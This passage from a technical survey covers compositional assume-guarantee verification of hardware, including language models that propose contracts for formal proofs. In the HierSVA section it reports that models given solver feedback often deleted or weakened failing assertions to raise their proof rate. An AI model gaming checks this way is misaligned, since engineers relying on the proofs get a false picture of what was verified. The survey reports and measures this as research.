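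Namjoshi and Trefler's *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* gives a short proof that the rule is sound. Suppose that all the obligations hold but some property is false somewhere in a trace of S. Let k be the first cycle in which any property is false, and let pₘ be a property that is false in cycle k and has no other property false in that cycle before it in the order. Then everything in Θₘ is true in cycle k but pₘ is false, so Θₘ ⇒ pₘ is false in that cycle. By the definition of ▷, something in Δₘ must have been false in an earlier cycle, which contradicts the choice of k as the first cycle in which any property is false.

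The rule correctly fails on Rushby's two waiting processes. At the start, the first process has to guarantee "eventually x = 1" with no earlier cycles to rely on. The engineer can let it assume "eventually y = 1" in the same cycle by placing that property earlier in the order. But then the second process has to guarantee "eventually y = 1" without assuming anything about x, and it can't.

McMillan applied the rule to Tomasulo's algorithm, which lets a processor execute instructions as soon as their inputs are available instead of in program order. Each instruction waits in a slot called a reservation station until its operands arrive, and another waiting instruction may have to produce them. The claim that operands eventually arrive and the claim that every instruction eventually delivers its result therefore depend on each other. But the instruction that produces an operand always enters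 the machine at least one cycle before the instruction that uses it, so the proof about operands in cycle t assumes the claim about results only up to cycle t − 1. A single delay like this is enough to prevent circular reasoning, so the proof about results may assume the claim about operands in cycle t itself.

The proof reduced to five model-checking problems with at most 20 state variables each, and took 3.2 seconds of processor time on a 233 MHz Pentium II. It covers any number of registers, reservation stations and execution units. It requires fairness constraints on the arbiters, because an arbiter that always ignored one instruction could delay it forever.

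### Checking the rule itself

McMillan only sketched the argument for soundness, and Rushby wanted one that a machine could check. He used PVS, a system from SRI International for writing specifications and proving theorems about them. His version covers two components and an extra assumption H about their surroundings:

⟨H⟩ X₁ ⟨P₂ ▷ P₁⟩

⟨H⟩ X₂ ⟨P₁ ▷ P₂⟩

therefore ⟨H⟩ X₁ ∥ X₂ ⟨G(P₁ ∧ P₂)⟩

Rushby and his collaborators defined temporal logic in a few dozen lines, defined a component as a relation between one state and the next, and proved the rule by induction on the cycle number. The final proof is only a few commands long. Their first attempt had been long and difficult, and Rushby says other groups had apparently spent months on similar efforts without success. He left open the case of more than two components, which he considered a technical challenge and did not expect to add much insight.

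This settles soundness for two components, though without the same-cycle assumptions of the full rule. Soundness means that the rule never proves anything false. Whether it can prove everything true is a separate question, and Namjoshi and Trefler showed that it cannot. (They first published the result in a conference paper, *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000).)

In their example, two components juggle four tokens. Component M₁ has bits l₁ and r₁ for its left and right hands, and M₂ has l₂ and r₂. In every cycle, l₁ takes the old value of r₂, r₁ takes the old value of l₁, l₂ takes the old value of r₁, and r₂ takes the old value of l₂. All four bits start at 1, so they stay at 1. The engineer wants to prove only that l₁ and l₂ are always 1. When the tool checks M₁, it may assume that l₁ and l₂ were 1 in all earlier cycles. But the next value of l₁ comes from r₂, which neither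 property covers and which may be 0 because M₂ is black-boxed. The check therefore fails, and no choice of order or sets makes it pass.

The engineer can easily get around this by proving more than she wants, namely that all four bits are always 1. Namjoshi and Trefler built this into a new rule. To prove G(g₁ ∧ g₂), the engineer picks two helper properties, h₁ and h₂, and proves that

M₁ satisfies (h₂ ∧ g₂) ▷ ((h₂ ⇒ g₁) ∧ h₁)

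M₂ satisfies (h₁ ∧ g₁) ▷ ((h₁ ⇒ g₂) ∧ h₂)

For the jugglers, h₁ is "r₁ = 1" and h₂ is "r₂ = 1". The new rule is sound and complete, so suitable helpers exist whenever the claim is true. The helpers need to mention only the signals that the two components share. This supports dividing a design at narrow interfaces, but the helpers may still be hard to find.

Maier's result is consistent with this one, despite his paper's title, because he defines completeness differently. He considers rules with a side condition that excludes invalid circular arguments, and proves that any such condition that can be checked on each component separately also excludes some valid arguments. Namjoshi and Trefler's rule is complete only because the engineer may invent helper properties that don't appear in the claim. Maier describes this as making proofs harder to find in exchange for making each component simpler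 to check.

Namjoshi and Trefler also showed that circular proofs are less special than they look. For the buffer, their translation gives

⟨true⟩ producer ⟨U ▷ O⟩

⟨U ▷ O⟩ buffer ⟨G(O ∧ U)⟩

and the ordinary one-way rule finishes the proof. The producer unconditionally guarantees that it won't be the first to break the protocol. The buffer, which satisfies O ▷ U by its own design, then has everything it needs for the induction. A similar translation turns any one-way proof into a circular one. Circular rules are therefore mainly a convenience, though a real one for designs in which two blocks exchange signals back and forth.

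### A deadlock that both checks miss

Many engineers don't use McMillan's rule in full. Agarwal and colleagues explain that an order over many properties is hard to maintain, and that the obligations are awkward to write as SystemVerilog assertions. For example, a direct translation of q ▷ p restarts the check in every cycle. Since q ▷ p always requires p in its first cycle, the restarted check requires p in every cycle, and the assumption q no longer helps. So engineers often use a simpler method, in which they assume the other block's properties everywhere and assert their own block's properties. This method is sound for safety properties, apart from a few traps, but unsound for liveness. The paper shows this on a simplified version of a real system.

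The system uses AXI4, an on-chip interface standard from Arm that connects a master, which issues reads and writes, to a slave, which carries them out. The slave sends write responses on one channel and read data on another. It raises BVALID to offer a write response, and the master raises BREADY to accept it. RVALID and RREADY do the same for read data, and RLAST marks the last piece of a read. In this example a read has one or two pieces. The two liveness properties are:

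- Accept, for the master: if the slave offers a write response, the master eventually accepts it.
- Finish, for the slave: if the master has accepted a piece of read data that is not the last, the slave eventually offers the last one.

The standard lets the two channels operate independently, but to save space, this master and slave each put both kinds of response into a single queue with two places. The master handles responses strictly in order and cannot remove a read from its queue until all the read's pieces have arrived.

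Suppose the slave has a two-piece read and two write responses to send, and orders them as follows: first piece of the read, write response 1, write response 2, last piece of the read. The master accepts the first two items, and then its queue is full.

| Queue | Front | Back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Master (received) | first piece of the read | write response 1 |
| Slave (still to send) | write response 2 | last piece of the read |

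The slave now raises BVALID for write response 2. The master keeps BREADY at 0 because it is waiting for the last piece of the read. That piece is behind write response 2 in the slave's queue, so the slave never sends it, and neither block can proceed. When the tool checks the master and the slave together, both properties fail.

But the two real blocks were too large to check together, and different designers had written them, so each would be checked separately. When the tool checks the master, it assumes Finish, which means that the last piece of the read always arrives eventually. The master then clears its queue and accepts the write response, so Accept passes. When the tool checks the slave, it assumes Accept, which means that the master always accepts write response 2 eventually. The slave then sends the last piece, so Finish passes. An engineer who combined the two results would conclude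 that the system cannot deadlock.

The slave can behave exactly as it does in the deadlock, but in every trace where it never sends the last piece, the master never accepts write response 2. Such a trace violates Accept, so the tool excludes it before checking Finish. Rushby's two waiting processes have the same problem, but here it is hidden inside an industry-standard protocol.

Agarwal and colleagues then tried McMillan's rule. To use it, the engineer has to prove Finish on one of the blocks, and the most that she can ever assume is that Accept and Finish were both true in all earlier cycles and that Accept is true in the current one. The paper runs these checks on each block, with and without the same-cycle assumption:

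(Accept ∧ Finish) ▷ Finish

(Accept ∧ Finish) ▷ (Accept ⇒ Finish)

All four checks fail, and weaker assumptions could only make them harder to pass, so the rule cannot prove that the system is free of deadlock.

The check on the slave fails because Finish becomes false before Accept does. Finish becomes false in the cycle when the master accepts the first piece, because the last piece never comes. Accept becomes false only later, when the slave offers write response 2. Nothing that was true before Finish became false prevents it from doing so. On the master, Finish ▷ Accept passes because an unfinished read that blocks a write response is always older than the response, so Finish in an earlier cycle already guarantees that the read will end.

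Agarwal and colleagues also found a hazard in the SystemVerilog language. Before 2009, an engineer could write `a |-> ##[0:$] b` to state that b must eventually follow a. Under the 2009 standard, that expression is true whatever the circuit does, and tools typically don't warn about it. The operator `s_eventually` expresses the intended meaning.

### Deadlines expose the deadlock

Replacing "eventually" with a deadline turns both properties into safety properties, which makes the simple method sound again. Agarwal and colleagues gave the master 8 cycles to accept a write response and tried different deadlines for the slave's last piece of read data. When they checked one block, they assumed the other met its deadline.

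| Slave's deadline | Check on the master | Check on the slave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| up to 9 cycles | pass | fail |
| 10 or 11 cycles | fail | fail |
| 12 cycles or more | fail | pass |

With a deadline of 8 cycles for each block, the slave fails, and the counterexample shows a master that is slow to accept a write response. An engineer might reasonably blame the master and give the slave more time. With 12 cycles the slave passes, but the master now fails, because it may have to wait up to 12 cycles for the read to finish and has only 8 to accept the response. Other deadlines for the master gave similar results. No choice of deadlines can make both checks pass, because the induction would then prove that the connected system meets both deadlines, and the connected system deadlocks.

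If a deadline is too short, the tool reports failures in a design that works. But an engineer who has to keep raising one deadline and then the other at least learns that something is wrong. In the liveness version, both proofs passed despite the problem.

### Loops within a single cycle

Safety properties have problems of their own. The first arises when the blocks rely on each other within one clock cycle. Block A drives a signal f, and block B copies f to a signal g without delay. A must guarantee that f is 1. B must guarantee that g is 1, and that g is 0 whenever f is 0.

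When the tool checks A, g is a free input constrained by B's two guarantees. Suppose A sets f to 0 in cycle 5. One guarantee then requires g to be 0 and the other requires it to be 1, so g has no legal value and the tool finds no counterexample. As long as f is 1 at reset, the tool reports that f is always 1, whatever logic drives it. When the tool checks B, it assumes that f is 1, and both guarantees follow because g is a copy of f. In the actual circuit, f and g can both become 0 in cycle 5.

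The induction fails because each proof used the other block's property in cycle 5 itself, where both properties fail. McMillan's rule does not permit this, since each property would have to come before the other in the order. Tools warn about a loop of gates that runs through both blocks, but half of this loop consists of properties, and Agarwal and colleagues report that tools give no warning in this case.

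### Dead ends

The other trap affects the packet queue from the start of this discussion. Suppose block B has a bug and sometimes raises `pop` when the queue is empty, but only in cycles when `push` is 0. This violates U, the property that the tool asserts on B, so the tool should find it immediately.

It does reach the failure. But `ctr` has four bits and was at 0, so subtracting 1 wraps it around to 15. In the next cycle, the tool must respect the assumption O, `ctr + push <= 8`. With `ctr` at 15, neither value of `push` satisfies it, so the trace cannot continue. Engineers call such a state a dead end, and some tools discard every trace that reaches one. Every trace that shows this bug reaches a dead end, so such a tool reports that B never underflows.

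Discarding dead ends can spare engineers false alarms. Suppose an input must never keep the same value for three cycles in a row. An engineer may write a small state machine that enters an error state after a violation, and then assume that the machine never enters that state. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 breaks the rule in cycle 5, but the machine reaches its error state only in cycle 6. If the design fails on this input in cycle 5, the engineer will regard the counterexample as a false alarm, and a tool that discards dead ends won't report it. The SystemVerilog standard doesn't specify whether tools should discard dead ends. Some tools keep them unless the user asks otherwise, while others remove traces that get stuck immediately or one cycle later but keep those that get stuck later.

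In the buffer's case, discarding dead ends lets a broken assumption in cycle t + 1 excuse a failure in cycle t, and the induction permits assumptions only about the past. Agarwal and colleagues recommend writing assumptions so that dead ends cannot arise. Here it is enough to state O as

`(ctr == 8) |-> !push`

which says that the producer must not push when the count is exactly 8. As long as the count stays between 0 and 8, this means the same as before. When `ctr` wraps around to 15, however, the new version is satisfied, the trace continues, and the tool reports the underflow. The authors would prefer not to rely on engineers noticing such cases, and ask for tools that check for dead ends directly and return a trace that leads into one.

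## Where the assumptions come from

The proof rules take the assumptions as given, but somebody has to find them, and this step usually takes the most effort. If an assumption is too weak, the block fails its own check, as the buffer did when the producer could push every second cycle. If it is too strong, the block passes but its neighbour cannot meet the assumption. For example, any buffer is safe if the producer never pushes, but no useful producer satisfies that assumption. An assumption also has to be small, or checking the blocks separately saves no work.

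### Abstractions written by hand

In *You Assume, We Guarantee* (1998), Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani reported that when they applied assume-guarantee rules to large verification problems, success depended critically on their descriptions of each part's surroundings. They had to write these descriptions, which they call abstraction modules, by hand.

The worked example is a processor with a three-stage pipeline. The first stage fetches an instruction's operands, the second computes the result, and the third writes it to the register file, the small memory that holds the processor's working values. The specification is a simpler machine that completes each instruction in a single step. The aim is to prove that the simpler machine could produce every sequence of outputs that the pipeline produces.

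The first attempt to divide the proof used no abstractions. The output unit reads the register file, so its check had to include the register file. The register file depends on the second stage, which depends on the first stage and the operand logic. By the time the check passed, it included the entire pipeline, so dividing the proof saved almost nothing.

The operand logic is the complicated part. An instruction may need a result that the pipeline has computed but not yet written, so the logic has to look for it in the later stages. In the simple machine the registers are always up to date, so the researchers could describe all the operand logic in one line, which sets the operand equal to the current value of its register in the simple machine. This line does not constrain the operand while the pipeline is stalled. Another line sets the pipeline's register file equal to the simple machine's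 register file two cycles earlier. Each description needs its own proof, and these proofs rely on one another, but each is smaller than the original proof.

Henzinger and colleagues also verified a communication protocol and a version of Tomasulo's algorithm. The protocol had 110 one-bit registers, and the tool could not check the whole design at once. The divided proof used 13 checks with 15 to 75 registers each, and all of them succeeded. The tool also could not check the whole design for Tomasulo's algorithm, which had 67 registers, but the largest of the 11 separate checks had only 35. A check with 75 registers therefore succeeded where one with 67 had failed, presumably because the hand-written descriptions have few reachable states, however many registers they have.

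Their tool, Mocha, could select which descriptions to include in each check, but a person had to come up with them by noticing, for example, that the forwarding logic computes something simple.

### The weakest assumption

For a given block and safety property, there is a best possible assumption, at least in principle. The weakest assumption allows every behaviour of the surroundings that keeps the property true and forbids every behaviour that could break it. So the connected system satisfies the property exactly when the surroundings satisfy the weakest assumption. In symbols, for a block M with internal signals h and a property P, it is

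A_w = for all h, (M ⇒ P)

Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer showed in 2002 how to compute it for finite models whose traces are sequences of actions. A one-place buffer illustrates the construction. The producer sends an entry with `push`. The buffer removes it with an internal action, `drain`, and then signals `ready`. If a second entry arrives while the first is still there, the buffer performs another internal action, `overwrite`, and loses the first entry. The property to verify is that `overwrite` never happens.

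| State | Situation | Possible actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | empty | `push` leads to 1 |
| 1 | holds an entry | `push` leads to 2, `drain` leads to 3 |
| 2 | a second entry has arrived | `overwrite` |
| 3 | empty again, not yet announced | `ready` leads to 0, `push` leads to 1 |

The construction has five steps.

1. Join the buffer to an error-detecting copy of the property, a small machine that enters an error state if `overwrite` occurs. In the joined machine, `overwrite` leads from state 2 to the error state.
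2. Hide the internal actions `drain` and `overwrite`, which the producer can neither see nor influence. Only `push` and `ready` remain visible.
3. Propagate the error backwards through hidden actions. In state 2 the buffer can reach the error without any further action from the producer, so state 2 counts as an error too. A `push` in state 1 now leads directly to an error. (If this step reached the starting state, no producer could make the buffer safe.)
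4. Make the result deterministic. After a `push`, the buffer may be in state 1 or, if it has already drained, in state 3. The producer cannot tell which, so the two become one combined state. Another `push` there might cause an error, so it counts as an error. If the buffer can never perform a visible action in some state, such as `ready` in state 0, that action leads to a new state where everything is allowed, because the connected system can never get there.
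5. Delete the error state and every transition into it.

The remaining rule is that the producer must wait for `ready` after each `push`. A producer that cannot distinguish state 3 from state 1 must wait even in state 3, where a `push` would do no harm.

The fourth step can take a lot of computation. A block with n states has up to 2^n combined states, so the assumption may be larger than the neighbour it was meant to replace. The construction also doesn't take the actual neighbour into account, so it computes the block's response to behaviour that this neighbour would never produce.

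### Learning an assumption

*Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) introduced a way to avoid much of this work. It uses L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown finite-state machine from the answers to queries about it. Here the unknown machine is the weakest assumption, and a model checker supplies the answers.

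L* starts with membership queries about whether the assumption should allow a particular finite sequence of actions. The tool runs that sequence on the block joined to its error-detecting property, and answers no if the run can reach the error state. L* records the answers in a table. When the table is consistent enough to describe a machine, that machine becomes the candidate assumption A.

The tool then checks the two premises of the one-way rule. It first checks the block under A. If this check fails, A is too weak, and the tool returns the offending sequence to L*. If it succeeds, the tool checks whether the neighbour satisfies A. If the neighbour does, the proof is complete. If not, the tool runs on the block a sequence that the neighbour can produce but A forbids. If that causes an error, the connected system has a real bug. Otherwise A was too strong, and L* uses the sequence to refine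 it.

Suppose the one-place buffer's producer counts free places, like the producer in the previous section, but starts at 1 and counts up on `ready`.

| Candidate | What it allows | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | every sequence | the buffer fails on `push`, `push` |
| 2 | no second `push` until `ready` has come | the buffer passes, but the producer fails on `ready`, `push`, `push` |
| 3 | the same, but anything after a `ready` that the buffer could not have sent | both pass |

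The second failure is a false alarm. The producer would push twice if it received `ready` before it had sent anything, but the buffer never sends `ready` that early. The third candidate is the weakest assumption. With a simpler producer that waits for `ready` after every `push`, L* would have stopped at the second candidate, which is smaller. If the producer had pushed twice without waiting, the tool would have run `push`, `push` on the buffer and found a real bug.

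Each new candidate assumption has more states than the last, but none has more than the weakest assumption, so the search always ends. *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Abd Elkader, 2016) reviews later improvements, several of which reduce the number of actions in the assumption. In one case study, using fewer actions meant that checking the system in parts took about a tenth of the computing resources needed to check it whole.

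The third candidate needed an extra state only to cover a sequence that the buffer never allows. In the one-way rule, the assumption has to cover everything that the neighbour could do in any surroundings. A circular rule avoids this, and Abd Elkader automates one with three premises:

M₁ satisfies g₂ ▷ g₁

M₂ satisfies g₁ ▷ g₂

g₁ ∥ g₂ satisfies P

Here ▷ works as in McMillan's rule, so each component relies only on the other's past behaviour. The assumptions g₁ and g₂ now depend on each other, which makes them harder to learn. Suppose the first premise fails because M₁ can perform a sequence σ and then an action a, where g₂ allows σ but g₁ forbids σa. The tool can fix this by making g₂ forbid σ or g₁ allow σa, but it doesn't yet have enough information to choose. Abd Elkader's algorithm records the choice as a logical constraint and passes all the constraints to a SAT solver, a program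 that looks for values that make a formula true. The solver first looks for assumptions with very few states in total, and raises the limit only when none satisfy the constraints.

The algorithm always ends with either a proof or a real counterexample. Abd Elkader compared it with an L* tool that used the one-way rule. In every example, g₁ and g₂ together had fewer states than the single assumption L* learned, and the algorithm was much faster on the larger examples.

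### Does dividing the system save anything?

A small assumption is useful only if finding it and checking both components take fewer resources than checking the whole system. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke tested this in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. For a set of concurrent systems and properties, they tried every way of dividing each system into two parts and generated the assumptions automatically, using the verification tools FLAVERS and LTSA. They enlarged the systems by adding copies of the repeated tasks.

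Dividing the system helped in only a few cases, and even then the tools could verify systems only a few sizes larger than those they could verify whole. The researchers called the result discouraging and said it raised doubts about whether the method was useful at all.

This is serious evidence against the hope that an engineer can divide a system anywhere and have a tool find the assumptions. It is weaker evidence against assume-guarantee reasoning as chip designers use it, because the study did not test circular rules or hand-written abstractions like those for the pipeline. L* uses only information about which sequences cause an error, so it cannot take into account the designer's reason for putting an interface in a particular place.

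### Calculating a contract

When the contracts are short formulas, a tool can sometimes calculate the missing one. Pacti's extension to behaviour over time, by Narter and colleagues, can compose contracts and also compute a quotient from a contract for the whole system and one for an existing component. The quotient is the contract that the missing component has to satisfy. The exact quotient requires no more of that component than the system needs, so it is the contract counterpart of the weakest assumption.

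In their emergency-braking example, the vehicle follows a commanded speed to within 0.5 metres per second. The system must keep the next speed low enough that one second of travel leaves at least 1 metre to the obstacle. If the obstacle is d metres away, the speed can be at most d − 1 metres per second, so a supervisor that commands at most d − 1.5 is safe. The system must also make progress, so the supervisor must command at least 2 metres per second infinitely often when the road is clear.

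The difficulty is in removing the signals that the missing component cannot see. To find a condition that guarantees φ in a context Γ without mentioning such a signal p, the tool would ideally compute

for all p, (Γ ⇒ φ)

which has the same shape as the weakest assumption. Narter and colleagues restrict their formulas to a class called GR(1), which combines conditions on the starting state, conditions that always hold, and conditions that hold infinitely often. The exact answer can fall outside this class. Their procedure therefore looks at a limited number of consecutive steps and accepts a safe approximation.

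The approximation can be too strong. In one small example, the exact answer is a sensible condition on two other signals, but the procedure returns "false", a condition that nothing can meet. This answer is safe, because nobody can prove that it holds, but it gives the engineer nothing to build. The time for this step can also rise quickly. On one family of purely Boolean problems, it rose from 0.06 seconds with two signals to remove to 27 seconds with six, and to more than ten minutes with eight. On problems in linear arithmetic, removing eight signals took less than a second.

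Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, divide the search for an inductive invariant, a formula that is true at the start, stays true after every step and implies the property being proved. Many safety proofs depend on one, but finding it for a whole system is hard because it must stay true after every step that any component can take. Dardik and Kang give each component a contract and look for an invariant that only has to stay true after that component's steps. Together, these local invariants form an invariant for the whole system. Dardik and Kang applied the method to two distributed protocols, including an industrial one from the database company MongoDB that they describe as beyond all existing automatic methods. They still needed some manual work to find the MongoDB protocol's invariant.

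### Language models that propose contracts

Choosing where to divide a proof and what to assume at the boundary seems to require the kind of insight Henzinger and colleagues had about the pipeline. Several groups now ask language models to suggest both, and accept a suggestion only if it passes a solver's check. A bad suggestion can therefore waste time but cannot produce a false proof of the stated property.

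Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SLED-IFV*, use this approach to prove that a circuit does not leak secrets. They make two copies of the circuit, give them the same public inputs but different secrets, and ask the solver to prove that the observable outputs always agree. These proofs are hard because the solver has to reason about both copies at once. Their system, SLED-IFV, asks Claude Opus 4.7 to choose between two kinds of help, or to combine them:

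- Functional simplification replaces a complicated region of the circuit with a short law about its inputs and outputs. The solver proves the law on the real region, and then uses it in the main proof. A masked multiplier, for example, splits each value into random shares. The law leaves the individual shares free and says only what they combine to.
- Relational strengthening adds facts about the two copies, such as that their counters always agree. The solver has to prove these facts along with the original property, so it never takes them on trust.

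The nine benchmarks come from real RTL, including parts of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and two small processors. In the table, the time with help covers all the proofs the method requires.

| Benchmark | Kind of help | Solver alone | Solver with help | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `masked_mult` | functional | 39.3 s | 0.84 s | 47× |
| `gs_div` | functional | 281.4 s | 7.1 s | 40× |
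| `otbn_sec_add` | functional | 1,224 s | 2.0 s | 603× |
| `keccak_chi` | functional | 1,459 s | 59.0 s | 25× |
| `picorv32` | relational | 212 s | 57.7 s | 3.7× |
| `ibex` | relational | no proof in 12 hours | 55.8 s | — |
| `hmac` | relational | 502 s | 21.7 s | 23× |
| `hmac_shadone` | relational | 8,020 s | 26.0 s | 310× |
| `mini_cipher` | both | no proof in 12 hours | 13.8 s | — |

These times exclude the language model's running time, which is about 25 seconds per attempt, usually for one to four attempts. Including it cancels most or all of the time saved on `masked_mult`, but hardly matters for the two proofs that had run for 12 hours without finishing. On `mini_cipher`, the solver still didn't finish within 12 hours when given either kind of help alone.

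The model often needs the solver's feedback. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet's first suggestion was good enough for six of the nine benchmarks. For the other three, it suggested the right kind of help but in the wrong place, and it corrected all three after feedback from the failed checks.

SLED-IFV also guards against proofs that succeed for the wrong reason. It tests for this by replacing each law with a false one and by adding a leak to the circuit. The solver has to find a counterexample in both cases before the system accepts the proof. The controlling program rejects any suggestion that changes the original property or adds an assumption.

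### Contracts for a whole hierarchy

*HierSVA* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to write the assertions and assumptions for a module itself, whereas SLED-IFV fixes the property in advance. The modules come from BaseJump STL, a hardware library used in several manufactured chips, and some contain up to nine levels of smaller modules.

The method works from the bottom up. Once a module is finished, its contract is used to check the module that contains it, with its assertions becoming assumptions and vice versa, as they did for the packet queue. The tool black-boxes everything further down, so each check involves only one module's own logic and the contracts one level below.

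A model writes the assertions, and a commercial tool, VC Formal, tries to prove them and returns the failures. Nie and colleagues used several models in this loop to build a reference set for 342 modules. They kept a module only if the tool proved every assertion and the proofs depended on every statement in the design. The assertions also had to detect every fault the tool injected, except those that people had excluded as impossible to detect meaningfully with assertions.

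Twelve language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then had one attempt at each of the 342 modules, with the reference contracts of the inner modules already loaded.

| Measure | Average over the twelve models |
| --- | --- |
| Modules for which the assertions compiled | 67.1% |
| Assertions proved, excluding vacuous proofs | 82.1% |
| Assertions proved only vacuously | 2.7% |
| Injected faults detected | 70.2% |
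| Part of the design that the proofs depended on | 36.2% |

Most of the design had no effect on what the models proved, despite the high proof rate. A model can get a high proof rate by asserting things that are easy to prove. The problem was worst high in the hierarchy, where the proofs depended on only 5.9% of the design at the second-highest level, compared with 75.5% at the bottom. This is bad for contracts because the blocks have to fit together at the upper levels.

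When five of the models could respond to feedback from the tool on 40 of the modules, three of these measures improved on average. The share of assertions proved rose by 21 percentage points, the share of injected faults detected by 11, and the share of the design that the proofs depended on by 13. But the models often deleted or weakened assertions that failed, which raised the proof rate and sometimes reduced the number of faults detected.

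*Rtl2lean* (Lyu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) translates RTL into Lean, a system that checks mathematical proofs, and queries a model for intermediate results when a proof gets stuck. Lean accepted all 403 theorems about six small designs, but the reported run used fixed proof templates and never called a model, so it provides little evidence about how well models would do.

*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to software, with a contract for each function. Its system, BMC-Agent, addresses the danger of assumptions that are too strong. In one example, a function reads four bytes from memory. The model first generates the assumption that the address is not null. The solver's check shows that this is too weak, because fewer than four bytes may be readable there, so the model generates a stronger assumption, that four bytes must be readable.

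This removes the counterexample, but an assumption that hid a real bug would remove it too. BMC-Agent therefore uses the solver to check whether the function's known callers satisfy the new assumption, and rejects it if they don't. On 29 Linux driver tasks that each contained a reachable error, BMC-Agent found 18 of the errors, while the same solver without the language model found 10. Its proofs cover only executions up to a chosen length. They also cover only the known callers, so an outside program could still pass a short piece of memory to the function.

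None of these checks can show that the top-level property is the right one. In SLED-IFV, people decide which values are secret and which outputs an attacker can observe. If they omit an output, the solver can accept a correct proof even though the circuit leaks secrets through that output.

Nie and colleagues tested what happens when the models have to decide what a design should do. They took 28 pairs of correct and faulty designs, gave each model the faulty version with an English description of the intended behaviour, and told it to follow the description. In the 211 trials where the tool could run the assertions on both versions, at least one assertion failed on the faulty design in 184. But at least one also failed on the correct design in 122, so the models' assertions often required something that the designers never intended.

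In the other 27 trials, no assertion failed on the faulty design. Injecting more faults would not necessarily have revealed the problem, because fault injection measures only whether the assertions detect changes to the existing design. Assertions that perfectly described a faulty circuit could pass every proof and detect every injected fault.

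## What block-by-block verification has achieved on real chips

Engineers have proved large parts of commercial processors correct, and one company relied on the proofs so heavily that it dropped most of its usual tests. Even there, the proofs did not cover the whole chip. At some level engineers still rely on tests, which limits what anyone can claim about the finished product.

### From block to whole chip

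A team first checks individual blocks against their contracts. It then joins several blocks into a subsystem and replaces some of them with their contracts, so that verification focuses on how the blocks work together. Finally, the team runs test programs on the RTL of the whole chip and compares the results with a reference model.

| Level | What the team checks | What the claim rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
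| Gates | The gates compute the same thing as the RTL | Proof |
| Block | The RTL keeps the block's contract | Proof, as long as the assumptions hold |
| Subsystem | The blocks work together, with contracts in place of some of them | Proof, if someone has proved each contract on the real block |
| Whole chip | Test programs give the right results | Tests |
| Manufactured chip | The same, on real hardware | Tests |

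Whole-chip tests are slow. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reports that a full simulation of the Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles per second, while the processor went on sale running at 2.66 billion. All the simulation before manufacture, on a large server farm, added up to no more than a few minutes of running time on one real chip. Teams can run a design much faster on a prototype made of reprogrammable chips. *Siemens Veloce proFPGA CS AI Chip Delivers Verification to Trillion‑Cycle Scale* (Cox, 2026) reports that Siemens and NVIDIA claim to have run trillions of cycles this way before the first silicon was available, though a 2.66 GHz processor runs a trillion cycles in about six minutes.

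The one advantage these tests have over block proofs is that they run the real blocks together, without replacing any with contracts, so they can reveal a wrong assumption that the proofs relied on.

### An out-of-order processor

The standard early example is McMillan's 1998 proof of Tomasulo's algorithm for out-of-order execution. He compared an arithmetic unit that used the algorithm with a much simpler machine that executed instructions in order. Henzinger and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for their pipeline.

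Whenever an instruction starts waiting in a reservation station, the proof records the operands and the result that the simple machine computes for it. These records exist only in the proof, so the circuit can't use them. McMillan then split the claim into lemmas that roughly follow an instruction through the machine:

1. If a register is waiting for a station's result, the recorded result of that station is the correct value for the register.
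2. If one station is waiting for another station's result, the recorded result of the other station is the correct operand.
3. The operands that a station actually receives are correct.
4. The results that come back from the execution pipeline are correct.
5. The values that end up in the registers are correct.

The last three depend on one another. Operands come from registers and returning results, results depend on operands, and registers take their values from results. McMillan's circular rule allows this circularity. Each check includes at most two of the registers or stations and leaves the rest as free variables.

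With 16 stations and 32-bit data, the lemma about one station waiting for another still has 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 cases, one for each combination of two stations and a bit position. Because the stations are interchangeable here, and so are the bits, the tool needs to check only two representative cases. For a unit with 16 registers, 16 stations and a single four-stage adder, all the checks took 92 seconds in total on a 266 MHz Pentium II.

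They also exposed a design error. An instruction missed an operand if it arrived at the same moment the operand was returning from the pipeline. McMillan had to add a connection to the circuit for this case, and the 92 seconds are for the corrected version.

The proof covered one fixed configuration. It checked only safety properties, so a processor that always stalled would have passed. The design also did not handle interrupts or wrongly predicted branches. Splitting the proof into lemmas took what McMillan called substantial human insight, although the proof text was much shorter than the design.

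Later work, including the liveness proof of 1999, removed several of these limits. McMillan's *Verification of Infinite State Systems by Compositional Model Checking* extended the method beyond fixed configurations. Jhala and McMillan's *Microarchitecture Verification by Compositional Model Checking* verified a processor design with branch prediction, speculative execution, exceptions and reordered memory operations, and each new feature added little work to the proof. That is encouraging, because the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of features. But these were research designs, and a commercial team has to keep its proofs working while hundreds of engineers change the RTL.

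### Intel's execution cluster

Intel divides a processor core into a few very large blocks called clusters. The execution cluster does the calculations, while others fetch instructions, schedule them and handle memory. The Core i7's execution cluster implemented more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small steps that the processor breaks a program's instructions into. A cluster's RTL is usually a few hundred thousand lines long.

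Intel normally tested each cluster thoroughly and added proofs for the riskiest parts. For the Core i7 execution cluster, it made proofs the main method. The team still used simulation for early debugging and some stress tests, but dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list every interesting situation they can think of and run random tests until they have hit most of them. Five to eight people worked on the proofs at a time, for a total of about 20 person-years. Kaivola and colleagues say this effort was comparable to that of a normal testing team for a cluster, perhaps slightly larger.

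They mostly used symbolic simulation instead of model checking. An ordinary simulator feeds 0s and 1s into a circuit, whereas a symbolic simulator feeds in variables, so each output becomes a formula. One run of an adder with variables for its operands therefore covers every pair of numbers. For each microinstruction *op* and each port on which it can start, the team proved

D ∧ D_E ∧ D_I ⇒ result = spec(*op*, sources)

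Here D sets up the microinstruction, D_E contains assumptions about the cluster's environment, and D_I contains assumptions about its internal state. The engineers usually discovered these assumptions as they went along. When a proof failed, they looked for a bug or a missing assumption, and repeated this until the proof succeeded.

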